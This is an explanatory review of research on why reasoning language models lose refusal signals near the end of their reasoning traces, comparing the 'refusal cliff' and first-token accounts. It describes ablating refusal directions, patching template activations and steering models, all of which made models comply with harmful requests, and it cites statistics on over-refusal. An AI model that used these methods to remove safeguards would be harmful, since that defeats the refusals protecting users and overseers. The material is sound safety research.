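# The refusal cliff: the loss of refusal signals at the end of reasoning traces

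## How reasoning models refuse and how refusal is read from their activations

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers want these models to refuse harmful requests, but several open models comply even though their internal activity resembles that of a model about to refuse through nearly all of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that this resemblance ends abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer, and named the drop the refusal cliff. Other researchers think the outcome is decided at the first token of the reasoning, or by what the model writes in its reasoning.

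### The order of an exchange

Take a request that Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, put to several models: teach someone how to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards. The request comes first, followed by a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's text stops and the model's begins. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word, a piece of a word or a mark such as a line break.)

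The model then writes its reasoning trace. One trace for this request opens with the remark that someone is asking about identity theft. Another opens as though the model were working out for itself how the crime is done. The thinking-end template follows the trace. It is a closing tag with line breaks around it, and it is the same in every conversation. The model then writes its answer, which is either an apology or a set of instructions.

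A chat model without a reasoning trace starts its reply with its first token, so whether it refuses is usually settled while it processes the request and the fixed tokens that follow. It could start with "Sure" and refuse a sentence later, but safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the reply, so the opening tends to determine the rest. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that in a reasoning model, the outcome could be settled at more points. It could happen at the transition from request to trace, within the trace, or at the transition from trace to answer, and researchers have argued for each of these.

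### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

All the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the usual description, which comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each layer computes something from the vector at a token position and adds the result back to it. The sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream.

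Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. One layer then does this:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on position $i$ alone. Attention reads only from position $i$ and the positions before it. An attention layer has many heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns each of these positions a weight, with the weights summing to one, takes the weighted average of what it reads there, and writes the result into the residual stream at position $i$. Heads therefore move information between tokens. Because their outputs are added together, a researcher can examine one head's contribution separately.

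The closing tag in the thinking-end template starts from the same vector whether the trace before it dealt with credit-card theft or a cake recipe, and the MLPs process each position separately. Any difference between the two cases in the residual stream at that tag must therefore come through attention. Yin and colleagues likewise treat attention heads as the natural place to look for a cause, because the template is identical after harmful and harmless requests but the drop appears only after harmful ones.

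### The forerunner: safety decisions in the template region

Researchers were suspicious of template tokens before the refusal cliff was reported. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied six chat models and used "template region" to mean the sequence of fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Three of its four authors later co-wrote the cliff paper.

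Researchers paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same token length and measured which tokens the last template position attended to. On harmful requests, attention shifted from the instruction towards the template. In one attention head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it moved from a concrete noun in the request ("tea") to the token that names the assistant's role.

The team also ran a patching experiment to test whether the model depends on what it attends to, which attention weights alone don't establish. They gave the model a harmful request but replaced the information that attention heads read from a single region with the corresponding values from a harmless request. Replacing the template region's values in a few heads sharply raised a measure of the model's readiness to comply. Replacing the instruction region's values had much less effect, even across many more heads.

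When the template swap stayed in place while the models wrote full replies, and the wording of the requests was unchanged, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as they did under specialised jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get round refusals), and sometimes more often.

Leong and colleagues concluded that safety training had produced a shortcut, in which the model's initial decision relies on a summary of the request that collects in the template tokens. The request still affects the decision, but mostly through these few fixed tokens. A reasoning model has a second stretch of such tokens at the end of its trace, where the refusal cliff occurs.

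### Reading refusal with a probe

Patching changes what a model does. A probe only reads. The kind in question here is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the vector $h$ at some token position, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(W^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

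The total before squeezing is the logit. A logit of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90, a logit of 0 gives 0.50, and a logit of -2.2 gives 0.10. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. A fall in the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982, while an equal fall from 1 to -1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27.

Yin and colleagues trained their probe on vectors from the last layer at the final token before the answer, with the request, trace and thinking-end template included in the context. For the refusal class, they used harmful requests that the model had refused, counting a reply as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in its first 32 tokens. For the other class, they used harmless requests with ordinary answers. The two classes differ in harmfulness as well as refusal, which makes the probe's score harder to interpret.

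With 256 examples, the probe was more than 95 percent accurate on examples held back from training. The team then ran it on every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. The probe's output at each position is the refusal score.

### The refusal direction

A linear probe can succeed only if refusal corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of these vectors. The standard evidence for that came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They worked with 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each one they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

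$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate for each layer and template position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

The first intervention was an ablation, which means switching off a component of the model to see what changes. It removed the part of every vector that lies along $r$: $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. The models then answered harmful instructions that they had previously refused. The second intervention added $r$ to the vectors at one layer, and the models began refusing harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

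Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found a multi-dimensional "concept cone" of directions that control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven sets of prompts, including requests beyond a model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet steering a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

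The original account fits reasoning models less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30 percent in relative terms. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports an even weaker effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Ablating a direction estimated at the end of the prompt overturned 4 percent of refusals on new requests, and ablating one estimated at the last token of the trace overturned none.

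A probe can still predict refusal, because a property can be readable along one direction even when the model relies on several to produce the behaviour. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it has found what controls refusal.

### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Some reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, and the reward does not measure safety. Other reasoning models are distilled, meaning that a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's outputs, including its reasoning traces.

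Many studies of refusal use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-8B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B), two distilled models trained on about 800,000 samples generated by DeepSeek-R1. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 itself went through a later round of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts. DeepSeek documents no safety training for the two distilled models, so their refusal behavior presumably comes from DeepSeek-R1's samples or from the models they were built on.

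The two routes are not always clearly separate. Yin and colleagues count Qwen3-Thinking among the models trained by reinforcement learning, while Yamaguchi and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B as distilled from a larger model in the same family, without any reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with both reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written safety policies in its trace and reason about them, using rewards from a judge model.

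That extra training seems to matter. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and ranked GPT-OSS-20B among the three safest. All three were reasoning models, so a model can evidently write out a trace and still refuse well. The paper also warned that distillation and other late-stage training may systematically weaken safety.

### Benchmarks and scores

AdvBench and JailbreakBench contain harmful requests that are stated directly, and JailbreakBench has 100 of them. WildJailbreak contains both direct requests and adversarial ones that use deception or manipulation to get past a model's safeguards.

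The name StrongREJECT refers to both a set of harmful requests and an automatic grader. The grader takes the request and the final answer, but not the trace, and gives a score from 0 to 1 that reflects whether the model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing its answer was. Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the grader to requests from five benchmarks. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the StrongREJECT requests but sorted answers into safe and unsafe with the safety classifier Llama Guard, so the two papers' StrongREJECT numbers are on different scales.

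The most common summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. ASR is much safer to compare within a paper than across papers, because reported results can vary widely even for the same model and benchmark. For R1-8B on JailbreakBench, Yin and colleagues report 32 percent and Yang, Yu and colleagues report 45 percent, while *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model refused all 100 of the JailbreakBench instructions it was given. Different judges and sampling settings probably explain part of this variation.

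The choice of judge can greatly affect how many refusals are counted. In 50 responses that Yang, Meier and colleagues labelled by hand, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36 percent of the refusals, while a Llama Guard model found 84 percent.

A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect ASR of zero, so a second measure is needed. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the usual test for it is XSTest, whose harmless requests superficially resemble harmful ones. Yang, Yu and colleagues report both measures for R1-8B after several kinds of safety training. SafePath, which teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a sentence about safety, cut ASR on the StrongREJECT requests from 37.3 to 2.6 percent but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2 to 74.8 percent. STAR-1 cut ASR to a similarly low 0.3 percent but raised over-refusal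 only to 25.2 percent.

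## The view that refusal is lost in the last tokens before the answer

When a reasoning model explains how to use a stolen credit card, there are at least two possible causes. Its internal vectors may not have marked the request as harmful, so the model processed it like any ordinary question. Or the vectors may have marked the harm clearly, and the model complied anyway. The answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ, because a model that already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones only has to act on that distinction, not learn it. Yin and colleagues investigated which explanation fits the reasoning models that do badly on safety tests, and concluded that many of them do detect the harm.

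The team trained a probe to read the vectors rather than relying on the text of the traces, because earlier studies had found that written reasoning can misdescribe the process that produces an answer. For example, a trace might contain a remark that a request is dangerous, without that remark influencing what comes next.

### Ten models and their probes

Yin and colleagues tested ten open models. By their classification, five (QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Hermes4) learned to reason through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The other five are distilled models: R1-7B, R1-8B, a 14-billion-parameter relative of R1-7B, RealSafe-R1-7B and RealSafe-R1-8B. The RealSafe models are versions of R1-7B and R1-8B with extra safety training, so each can be compared with a close relative that differs mainly in how safely it behaves.

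The team measured the models' safety with Llama Guard 4 as the judge and found large differences. R1-7B gave harmful answers to 31.2 percent of JailbreakBench requests and 38.0 percent of WildJailbreak requests. The team counted every reply to a harmful request as either a refusal or a harmful answer, and left aside fake refusals and ambiguous replies. By that count, R1-7B refused about two thirds of the JailbreakBench requests. A "poorly aligned" model in this study is therefore one that refuses unreliably, so these models probably have some way of telling harmful requests apart.

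The probe's refusal examples were AdvBench requests that the model had refused, and its harmless examples came from UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations. The team discarded examples from the larger class until the two classes were the same size, then set aside a fifth of the data for validation.

It makes sense to train the probe on the last layer's vector at the final template token, because the transformer computes the first token of the answer from that vector. If any single vector shows whether an apology is about to follow, it should be this one.

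The team trained the probe for five passes over 256 examples with a batch size of 256, so its weights were updated only five times. The two classes must lie far apart for so little training to separate them so reliably. Because the validation examples came from the same sources as the training examples, the team also tested the probe on JailbreakBench, which was not used in training, and reported that it generalised well.

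The name "refusal score" can be confusing because Arditi and colleagues had already used it for a simpler measure. They scored a model's written reply 1 if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" anywhere, and 0 otherwise. Yin and colleagues' score is a prediction from a vector, and it can be computed at every token, including tokens hundreds of places before the answer begins.

### The rise, the plateau and the fall

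To overlay traces of very different lengths, the team rescaled token positions to run from 0, at the first token of the request, to 100, at the last token of the template.

Rescaling also compresses the end of the sequence, which matters most here. The point 99.5 is five tokens from the end of a 1,000-token sequence, but in a 5,000-token sequence it is 25 tokens from the end, which is probably still in the reasoning. An averaged curve on this scale can show that the score falls at the very end, but counting how many tokens the fall takes requires the individual positions.

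In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score climbs gradually, then plateaus at a high level for most of the reasoning. It drops abruptly at the last few positions.

The identity-theft request from the previous section can illustrate this, using numbers invented to show the shape of the curve. Suppose the whole sequence is 1,000 tokens long and the template takes up the last four.

| Part of the sequence | Tokens | Rescaled position | Refusal score (invented) |
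|---|---|---|---|
| The request and the fixed tokens after it | 1–40 | 0–4 | rises from 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Early reasoning, which notes that the request involves fraud | 41–200 | 4–20 | rises from 0.60 to 0.92 |
| The rest of the reasoning | 201–996 | 20–99.6 | stays near 0.92 |
| The thinking-end template | 997–1,000 | 99.6–100 | falls from 0.92 to 0.15 |

The model then begins its answer with a list of steps for stealing someone's identity, even though the probe's score at token 996 strongly suggested it would apologize and refuse. In a model without a cliff, the score would stay near 0.92 or rise slightly through the closing tag, and the model would refuse.

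Yin and colleagues measure the fall with a misalignment score, the plateau score minus the final score, which here is 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77. (They define the plateau score as an average over the plateau in one place and as its maximum in another, but the two are close when the plateau is flat.) A model that never detected the harm would have a misalignment score near zero, and so would a model that detected it and refused. The score is high only when the refusal signal is strong during the reasoning and then drops at the end.

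The main evidence for this view is that the refusal score stays high for hundreds of tokens and then collapses within a handful. The score should have stayed low throughout if the models had not detected the harm, as it would for a recipe request, and should have fallen gradually if they had detected it and then slowly reasoned their way towards helping.

Yin and colleagues describe the curves model by model but don't split them by outcome. Separate curves for refused and answered requests would strengthen their case. R1-7B refuses most direct requests but not all, so a curve averaged over all of them mixes the two outcomes. On their account, the two curves should be similar until the template and diverge there. If the answered requests already had lower plateaus, the outcome would have been partly settled before the template.

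### Where the fall happens

Yin and colleagues report four properties of the fall in refusal signals. The first is that it is confined to the thinking-end template, which comes after the model has finished its reasoning.

There are two good reasons to doubt that the closing tag and line breaks produce a low probe reading just because they are unusual input, whatever the model is about to do. First, the probe was trained on vectors from the end of this same template, where it separated refusals from ordinary answers very well, so its readings should be most reliable at the final position. Second, some models keep the refusal signal through their own closing tokens. Yin and colleagues report little or no cliff in Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which do well on the safety benchmarks. In such models the refusal score may even rise as the reasoning ends. Among the models with a cliff, the team examined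 R1-7B and R1-8B most closely.

The fact that the score does not fall after harmless requests is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score starts low and has little room to fall.

The second property is that the fall in the refusal score is much larger in the deep layers than in the shallow ones, which the team found in R1-7B and R1-8B. This would be expected if something in the deep layers were lowering the refusal score, since the layers' additions to the residual stream accumulate. It also fits the team's later claim that the attention heads responsible are mostly in deeper layers.

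The way the probe was trained could explain at least part of why the fall grows with depth. The team describes training it only on last-layer vectors. If they used the same probe on the shallower layers, the vectors there would have been unlike any it was trained on, and it might have detected little refusal signal to lose. The growth with depth is therefore probably best treated as consistent with suppression in the deep layers, but not as strong evidence for it. The fall is still clear in the last layer, which matters most for the outcome.

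### How high the plateau is

To judge how high the plateau was, Yin and colleagues compared it with the average refusal score on ordinary prompts and with the plateau of well-aligned models from the same family. For R1-7B and R1-8B, the RealSafe models are the natural comparison.

The plateaus of the poorly aligned models were comparable to those of their well-aligned relatives. The argument depends largely on this third property, because it means that, by the probe's measure, an unsafe model in the middle of its reasoning is about as ready to refuse as a safe one. If safety training had worked by teaching the RealSafe models to recognise harm, their plateaus should have been clearly higher, but the difference between the models appears at the end of the reasoning.

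The comparison is inexact because the probability curve is nearly flat at the top, so two plateaus could look equally high on a graph even if one model's signal were considerably stronger. If the safer model had the stronger signal, it might have enough left after the template to refuse, while the less safe model might not. Comparing logits would show whether this happens.

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as refusal intention, but given the probe's training examples, a probe that had mostly learned to detect harmful topics would also give high scores throughout such a trace. In that case, the plateau would still be evidence against the idea that the models miss the harm, but weaker evidence that they were about to refuse.

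### Cutting the reasoning short

The first three properties come from observing the models, and the fourth comes from an intervention. The team cut traces off at different lengths, inserted the closing tag, and made the model answer from the reasoning it had written so far. They then measured the misalignment score and how often the model refused.

With shorter traces, the cliff was smaller and the models refused more often. Yin and colleagues conclude that the cliff depends on the reasoning.

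The rise in refusals is the more important half of this result because it shows that the effect reached the models' behaviour. A smaller misalignment score alone could be an artefact. The refusal score climbs gradually at the start of a trace, so a trace cut off early may never reach the full plateau, and its score then has less far to fall. In the illustration above, cutting the trace at token 100 might leave a refusal score of 0.75 before the template. Even if the final score stayed at 0.15, the misalignment score would fall from 0.77 to 0.60 with no change in the outcome.

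The result also rules out the simplest explanation, that the closing tag switches off refusal by itself. The tag was present every time, but the outcome depended on how much reasoning came before it. This fits the attention-based account, because a longer trace gives the attention heads more text to draw on.

The finding that longer reasoning makes refusal less likely fits less well with the idea that the model is set on refusing until the last moment. Reasoning that supported refusal throughout should not have this effect. Something in the later reasoning, perhaps a plan for the answer or the start of a draft, seems to push the model towards compliance without lowering the refusal score as the model writes it. The probe learned to tell apologies from ordinary answers at the end of the template, so it might well miss such content in the middle of a trace, while the attention heads at the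 closing tag pick it up. On this reading, the push starts earlier in the reasoning and takes effect in the template.

Another possible explanation is that these models were trained on traces that ran to a natural end, so answering from an interrupted trace is unusual for them. With only a sentence or two of reasoning, R1-7B may behave more like an ordinary chat model and revert to whatever tendency to refuse it inherited from the model it was built on. That would also raise refusals, but it would explain little about how the cliff arises in a complete trace.

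### Refusal present but suppressed

From these results, Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models are "not inherently unsafe". According to them, the models identify harmful requests and maintain an intention to refuse while reasoning, but something suppresses it just before the answer. They trace the suppression to a small set of attention heads and argue that a few hundred well-chosen training examples are enough to undo it.

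The curve alone cannot show that the refusal signal is "suppressed." The score could fall because a component actively works against refusal, or because the model fails to carry the signal forward from the reasoning into the template. The probe cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires changing individual components, so the team's argument depends heavily on the experiments on attention heads.

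*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that, after harmless training on mathematics and code, open reasoning models complied with requests despite being aware that they were harmful. This supports Yin and colleagues' view that failing to recognise harm is not the main problem, but Yong and Bach describe a different mechanism. In their examples, the model persuades itself to comply during the trace, for instance by assuming without evidence that the user has a legitimate purpose. This shift happens in the written reasoning, well before the closing tag, and a person reading the trace could spot it.

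Developers and researchers have hoped to catch unsafe behaviour by reading what a model writes before it answers, or by running a probe on its vectors as it reasons. If the refusal cliff is real, either check can give false reassurance. A probe can correctly give a refusal score of 0.92 halfway through a trace, and the model can still go on to comply. A model might also comply after writing that a request is illegal, although Yin and colleagues measured vectors and did not count how many traces with a high plateau stated an intention to refuse.

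Their results also suggest that a check would work better at the last template token, where the score has already fallen but the model has not yet begun its answer. A system that read the probe there could prevent a harmful reply with only one reading per answer. But it would need access to the model's internal vectors. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method of choosing training examples, which works for open models but may be impractical for proprietary ones.

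## The view that the outcome is set at the first token of reasoning

Two studies from 2026 suggest that whether a reasoning model refuses is set at the start of its trace rather than the end. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, could usually predict from the first token of the trace whether a model would refuse. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that a refusal signal drops at that token, and that making the model start with a different word prevents many of its harmful answers. By contrast, if models stay ready to refuse until the thinking-end template, the requests they will refuse and the requests they will answer should look much alike when the reasoning begins.

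Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) anticipated this idea in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*. They trained a linear probe on activations from the reasoning and found that it predicted unsafe answers better than people or language models that read the text. The probe worked well even on early parts of the trace.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and her or his co-authors' four main models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

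The models differ widely in how readily they refuse. Qwen3-8B complied with 87 percent of the study's harmful requests and refused 6 percent of the harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-20B complied with 27 percent and refused 45 percent.

The team chose hard requests because most of these models already refuse nearly everything in AdvBench. The harmful pool held 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, an expert-written set about threats to national security and public safety. The harmless pool held 6,750 requests from five collections, most of which were built to provoke needless refusals. Four safety classifiers evaluated each final answer, and the team counted it as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

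Ri and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the last layer's vector at the first position of the trace, before any reasoning is visible. Unlike the probe that Yin and colleagues used, this one was trained on harmful requests that the model had answered as well as ones it had refused.

The main measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and the pool. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of refusals and the share of compliant answers it classified correctly, was 76 to 88 percent. (The conference abstract gives slightly different figures, at least 0.85 and about 90 percent.)

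A second probe, given only the text of the trace's first word, did little better than chance, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60 with the two pools combined. For Olmo-3-7B-Think it scored exactly 0.50, as expected if all of the model's traces open with the same word. So the vector contains information about the outcome that the first word doesn't.

That control doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that reads the request, which would be a more informative test. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 23 percent of the WildJailbreak requests and 45 percent of the FORTRESS ones, so knowing only which collection a request came from would help predict whether the model complied. By the first token of reasoning, the model has processed the whole request, and the vector may just summarise features that tend to lead to refusal later. The team also ran probes at 20 points along the input. The signal was weak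 over most of it and rose sharply near the end. This is consistent with a decision made just before the reasoning, but also with a summary that the model can complete only once it has the full request.

### The valley in the middle of the trace

To follow the signal through the trace, the team compared the vectors of requests that ended in refusal with those of requests that ended in compliance. At each rescaled position $t$ they computed a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio:

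$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

The ratio is the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors divided by the total spread within the groups. If the averages are 2 units apart and the spread is 8, the ratio is 4/8, or 0.5.

In all four models, the ratio is high at the first token, falls through the middle of the trace and rises again at the end. Five other models show the same U-shape, including R1-8B, one of the models in which Yin and colleagues found a cliff.

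Some of the valley probably comes from varied wording in the middle of traces, rather than from the model losing track of its decision and then recovering it. The ratio falls when the spread grows, even if the averages don't move. In the example above, doubling the spread to 16 halves the ratio to 0.25. Traces tend to open and close in similar ways, but halfway through, one may discuss the law while another lists ingredients. The valley also doesn't directly contradict the plateau, because $J$ measures how far apart two groups are, while the refusal score measures a level.

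### How much the rest of the trace changes

A high AUROC at the first token would matter less if the reasoning often overturned the outcome. Ri and colleagues tested this by sampling eight traces for each request, cutting each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and sampling eight final answers from every cut. If a share $q$ of those eight answers are refusals, the continuation variance is the average over traces of

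$$4q(1-q)$$

When seven of the eight answers are refusals, $q$ is 0.875 and the value is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. The value is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous result. Eight tosses of a fair coin would give an average value of 0.875 rather than 1, because they often don't split evenly.

The observed value was below 0.2 with only the first 20 percent of the trace, and it fell further with longer prefixes. An average of 0.2 could arise if four fifths of the truncated traces gave unanimous answers and the rest split evenly. The team concludes that the reasoning mostly follows a course set at its start.

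This result places the outcome early in the trace but doesn't show that it is set at the first token. A fifth of a 1,000-token trace is 200 tokens, enough for the model to write that a request is illegal. Continuation variance also measures agreement only among answers from the same cut, so it can miss a change between cuts. If all eight answers were refusals at 20 percent of the trace and all eight were harmful at 100 percent, the variance would be zero both times.

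Some change of that kind does seem to happen. Most of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when given longer portions of the trace, although GPT-OSS-20B tended to comply less. Yin and colleagues' experiment with shortened traces also suggests that such a change occurs. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

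The team also compared full reasoning with none, using 32 answers per request in each condition. The majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and the pool. No model improved with reasoning on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply too readily, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too readily.

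Reasoning therefore changed the majority outcome for up to 30 percent of requests, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the outcome is fixed before reasoning starts. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) gives reasoning an even larger role, reporting that reasoning models become less safe only when reasoning is on. It proposes training models to make the safety decision before they reason, using signals from a safe model, such as a reasoning model with reasoning turned off. Three of Ri and colleagues' four models shifted in the same direction, so the two papers disagree mainly about the size of the effect.

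### Changes of mind in the text

Traces sometimes appear to switch between refusing and complying. A model may write that a request is dangerous, then that the user might be a researcher, then that it should decline after all. To find out whether these switches matter, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 requests, half of them harmful. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In a check of the labels, all three models agreed on 64 percent of the sentences.

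Only 15 to 34 percent of traces contained a swing from one side to the other. For each swing, the team cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 final answers from each point. If 97 answers were refusals before the swing and 96 after it, the swing in the text hadn't changed the outcome.

Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of swings had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters of them occurred when at least 95 percent of the sampled answers already fell on one side. Swings with a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the text. The written reasoning can therefore affect the outcome, but in these models it seldom does so through an explicit change of mind.

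The method can miss modest changes. With 100 answers on each side, a rise from 50 refusals to 60 would not usually be statistically significant. The method also leaves out most traces, because their reasoning never changes sides. Steady reasoning might still keep the outcome from changing, and measuring swings can't show whether it does.

### Onset refusal collapse

Yang, Yu and colleagues studied the first token of reasoning by comparing distilled models with their instruction-tuned relatives, which are chat models that answer without a reasoning trace. They looked for the point where the distilled model's refusal signal diverges from that of its safer relative.

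To find a refusal signal that both models share, they first paired harmful requests with nearly identical harmless ones, for example replacing a tutorial on making a bomb with one on building a model. They used these pairs to identify the attention heads in the instruction-tuned model that contributed most to refusal. They then switched those heads off, recorded how each layer's contribution to the residual stream changed, and derived one refusal vector $v_l$ for each layer $l$.

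The vectors do affect refusal in the distilled models. Steering R1-8B along them lowered its attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench from 45 to 21 percent, and steering it in the opposite direction raised ASR to 75 percent. For R1-7B, ASR fell from 59 to 27 percent when steered along the vectors and rose to 87 percent when steered the opposite way.

The refusal projection at position $t$ is the average, over all $L$ layers, of how far the model's vector points along the refusal vector:

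$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$$

The projections of the two related models stay fairly close while the models process a harmful request. At the first generated token, the instruction-tuned model's projection remains high, but the distilled model's drops sharply. The team calls this drop "onset refusal collapse".

They measure the collapse using the gap between the two models, $G_t = S_t^{\text{IT}} - S_t^{\text{LRM}}$, where IT is the instruction-tuned model and LRM the reasoning model. They subtract the gap at the last prompt position from the gap at the first generated token, then divide by the average size of the four projections. Suppose the instruction-tuned model's projection stays at 10 while the reasoning model's falls from 9 to 1. The gap grows from 1 to 9, the average size is 7.5, and the collapse is 8/7.5, or 107 percent.

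| Distilled model | Instruction-tuned relative | Mean collapse on 100 harmful requests | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 189% | 180–200% |
| R1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | 15–25% |
| R1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 100% | 91–109% |

The gap widens in all three pairs, but by very different amounts, and the size of the collapse doesn't correspond to how unsafe the models are. R1-7B has by far the smallest collapse, yet it gave harmful answers to 49.2 percent of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 37.4 percent for R1-8B. A poor match between R1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may explain some of this, since R1-7B was distilled from a different model in the Qwen family, one built for mathematics.

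A more basic problem is that the instruction-tuned model is starting its answer at this token, often with the "I" of "I'm sorry", while the distilled model is starting its reasoning, usually with "Okay" or "Alright". A lower refusal projection might therefore mark the start of a trace and have little to do with whether the request is harmful. Yang, Yu and colleagues' results give this reading some support, because R1-8B also shows a noticeable drop on harmless requests, though R1-7B stays comparatively stable on them.

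The team also examined which words the model favours at each layer. In the deep layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rank highest and the usual openings of a refusal drop. This happens whether the model later refuses or gives a harmful answer, so the drop can't by itself explain why one request ends in refusal and another doesn't, though it could make refusal less likely overall.

This also helps to reconcile one study's finding of a strong signal about refusal at the first token with the other's finding that refusal collapses there. The general level of refusal could fall for every request while the differences between requests survive, and Ri and colleagues' probe needs only those differences.

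### Changing the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from interventions. They forced R1-7B and R1-8B to begin their traces with safety-related text, ranging from the single token "Safety" to "Let's think about safety first.", the eight-token opening that *SafePath* (2025) trains models to produce. In a separate test, they added the refusal vectors to the model's activations at the first token only.

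| Intervention at the first token | R1-7B, ASR on StrongREJECT | R1-8B, ASR on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Eight-token sentence | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal vectors added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

A one-word opening removed more than half of R1-7B's harmful answers and almost nine tenths of R1-8B's. Longer openings were not consistently better. These results show that the outcome could still be changed after the model finished processing the request.

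Forcing the eight-token sentence also increased over-refusal, raising refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 5.2 to 22.4 percent in R1-8B and from 13.2 to 38.0 percent in R1-7B. The team therefore developed a replacement called SafeToken, a single artificial token placed at the end of the input, and trained only that token. In R1-8B, it cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT to 2.2 percent, with over-refusal at 11.6 percent. In R1-7B, over-refusal stayed almost as high as with the sentence.

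Position matters a great deal for SafeToken. When the team trained the same kind of token for the beginning of the prompt, R1-8B's ASR was 41.9 percent, slightly worse than with no intervention. But this comparison covers only the start of the prompt and the start of the trace, so it doesn't show how well a similar token would work halfway through the reasoning or beside the closing tag.

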